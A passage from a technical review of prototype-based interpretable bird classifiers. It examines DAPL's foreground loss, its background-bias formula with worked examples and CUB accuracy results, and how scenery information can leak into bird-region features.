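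### A direct penalty for background matches

*Diverse by Design* (2026) adds a loss that uses information about where the bird is, which focal similarity and the closeness loss do not. Its model, DAPL (Diversity-Aware Prototype Learning), passes the feature map through ten attention heads, each of which combines information from across the photo differently. The model compares each of a species' ten prototypes with the output of a different head, which is meant to stop the prototypes from all matching the same part.

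The extra term, called the foreground loss, needs a mask of the bird for each training photo. It uses the mask to calculate each prototype's background bias:

background bias = total similarity in background cells / total similarity in all cells

Suppose a photo has only four cells. A prototype scores 3.0 and 1.0 on the two bird cells and 0.6 and 0.4 on the two background cells, so its bias is 1.0/5.0, or 0.20. The loss penalises only the part of the bias above a chosen threshold, so with a threshold of 0.25 this prototype has no penalty. If the bird and background scores were swapped, the bias would be 0.80 and the penalty 0.55.

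The formula adds up the whole similarity map, but the classifier uses only the highest score, and the two can disagree. Here are two invented cases with 49 cells:

| | Small bird, best match on its head | Large bird, best match on a twig |
|---|---|---|
| Bird cells | one at 4.0, nine at 0.1 | forty at 0.4 |
| Background cells | thirty-nine at 0.1 | one at 4.0, eight at 0.1 |
| Background bias | 3.9/8.8 = 0.44 | 4.8/20.8 = 0.23 |
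| Penalty at a threshold of 0.25 | 0.19 | 0 |

The prototype on the head is penalised because many background cells each match it weakly. The prototype on the twig is not penalised, even though its score depends only on the twig.

On CUB with a DenseNet161 backbone, DAPL's accuracy was 81.57% without the foreground loss and 81.69% with it. That is a difference of about seven of the 5,794 test photos, so the loss had no clear effect on accuracy. Coverage rose only from 0.589 to 0.596. This score combines the share of prototypes that match an annotated body part with the share of parts that some prototype matches. Diversity, which measures how evenly the prototypes spread over different parts, changed most, rising from 0.277 to 0.427.

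A stricter penalty made the model less accurate. Accuracy was 80.79% with a threshold of 0.01, which allows almost no activation on the background, and peaked at 82.02% with a threshold of 0.20 to 0.25. *Diverse by Design* attributes this to useful context at the edge of the bird, where a single cell can contain both feathers and background. Another possible explanation is habitat, since scenery also helps to identify the birds in CUB's test photos. Testing on photos with swapped backgrounds would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

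DAPL also restricts projection to training cells that are more than half covered by the bird. This keeps every prototype mostly on the bird, but it makes a prototype's location less informative about what it detects. If training has produced a prototype for water, projection will replace it with the nearest cell that is mostly bird, perhaps one at the waterline. A reviewer would then see part of a duck and have no reason to suspect that the prototype responds to water.

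### When the background is inside the bird's cells

All these methods assess a prototype by the cells or photos it matches, and none directly controls which pixels influence those cells. A cell on the bird can contain information about the background, as in the example of the gull's wing against blue water, so a model can avoid a penalty on background cells and still depend on the background.

For example, suppose a cell on an albatross's back holds a single number, equal to 0.6 times the darkness of the bird's feathers plus 0.4 times the blueness of the surroundings. The feathers have a darkness of 0.5 in every photo. The cell's number is then 0.7 when the bird is over the sea, where blueness is 1, and 0.3 when it is on a sandy nest, where blueness is 0.

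A prototype copied from the photo at sea has the value 0.7. With ProtoPNet's formula and an ε of 0.0001, the results are:

| Photo | Cell's number | d² | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albatross over the sea | 0.7 | 0 | 9.21 |
| Same albatross on sand | 0.3 | 0.16 | 1.98 |

If the prototype hardly matches any background cells, its background bias is close to zero in both photos and the foreground loss does not penalise it. Changing the background still removes almost four fifths of the score.

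DAPL is especially vulnerable to this problem because its attention heads let every cell draw on every other cell before the comparison with the prototypes. Pruning and Proto-RSet leave the backbone unchanged, as did ProtoPDebug in its bird experiments, so any information about the scenery remains in the cells. ProtoPool and ST-ProtoPNet train the backbone, but no term in their losses discourages it from mixing scenery into the bird's cells. Their accuracy figures, like DAPL's, come from ordinary test photos, which can't reveal the problem.

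Keeping background information out of the bird's features requires changing either how much of the image each feature draws on or the photos. PixPNet's smaller receptive fields and ProtoMask's separate crops limit how far background information can spread, although a small region at the bird's edge still contains some background. The masks that DAPL needs for its loss could also be used to paste the birds onto other backgrounds during training, as AutoBackSwap did with good results on Waterbirds.
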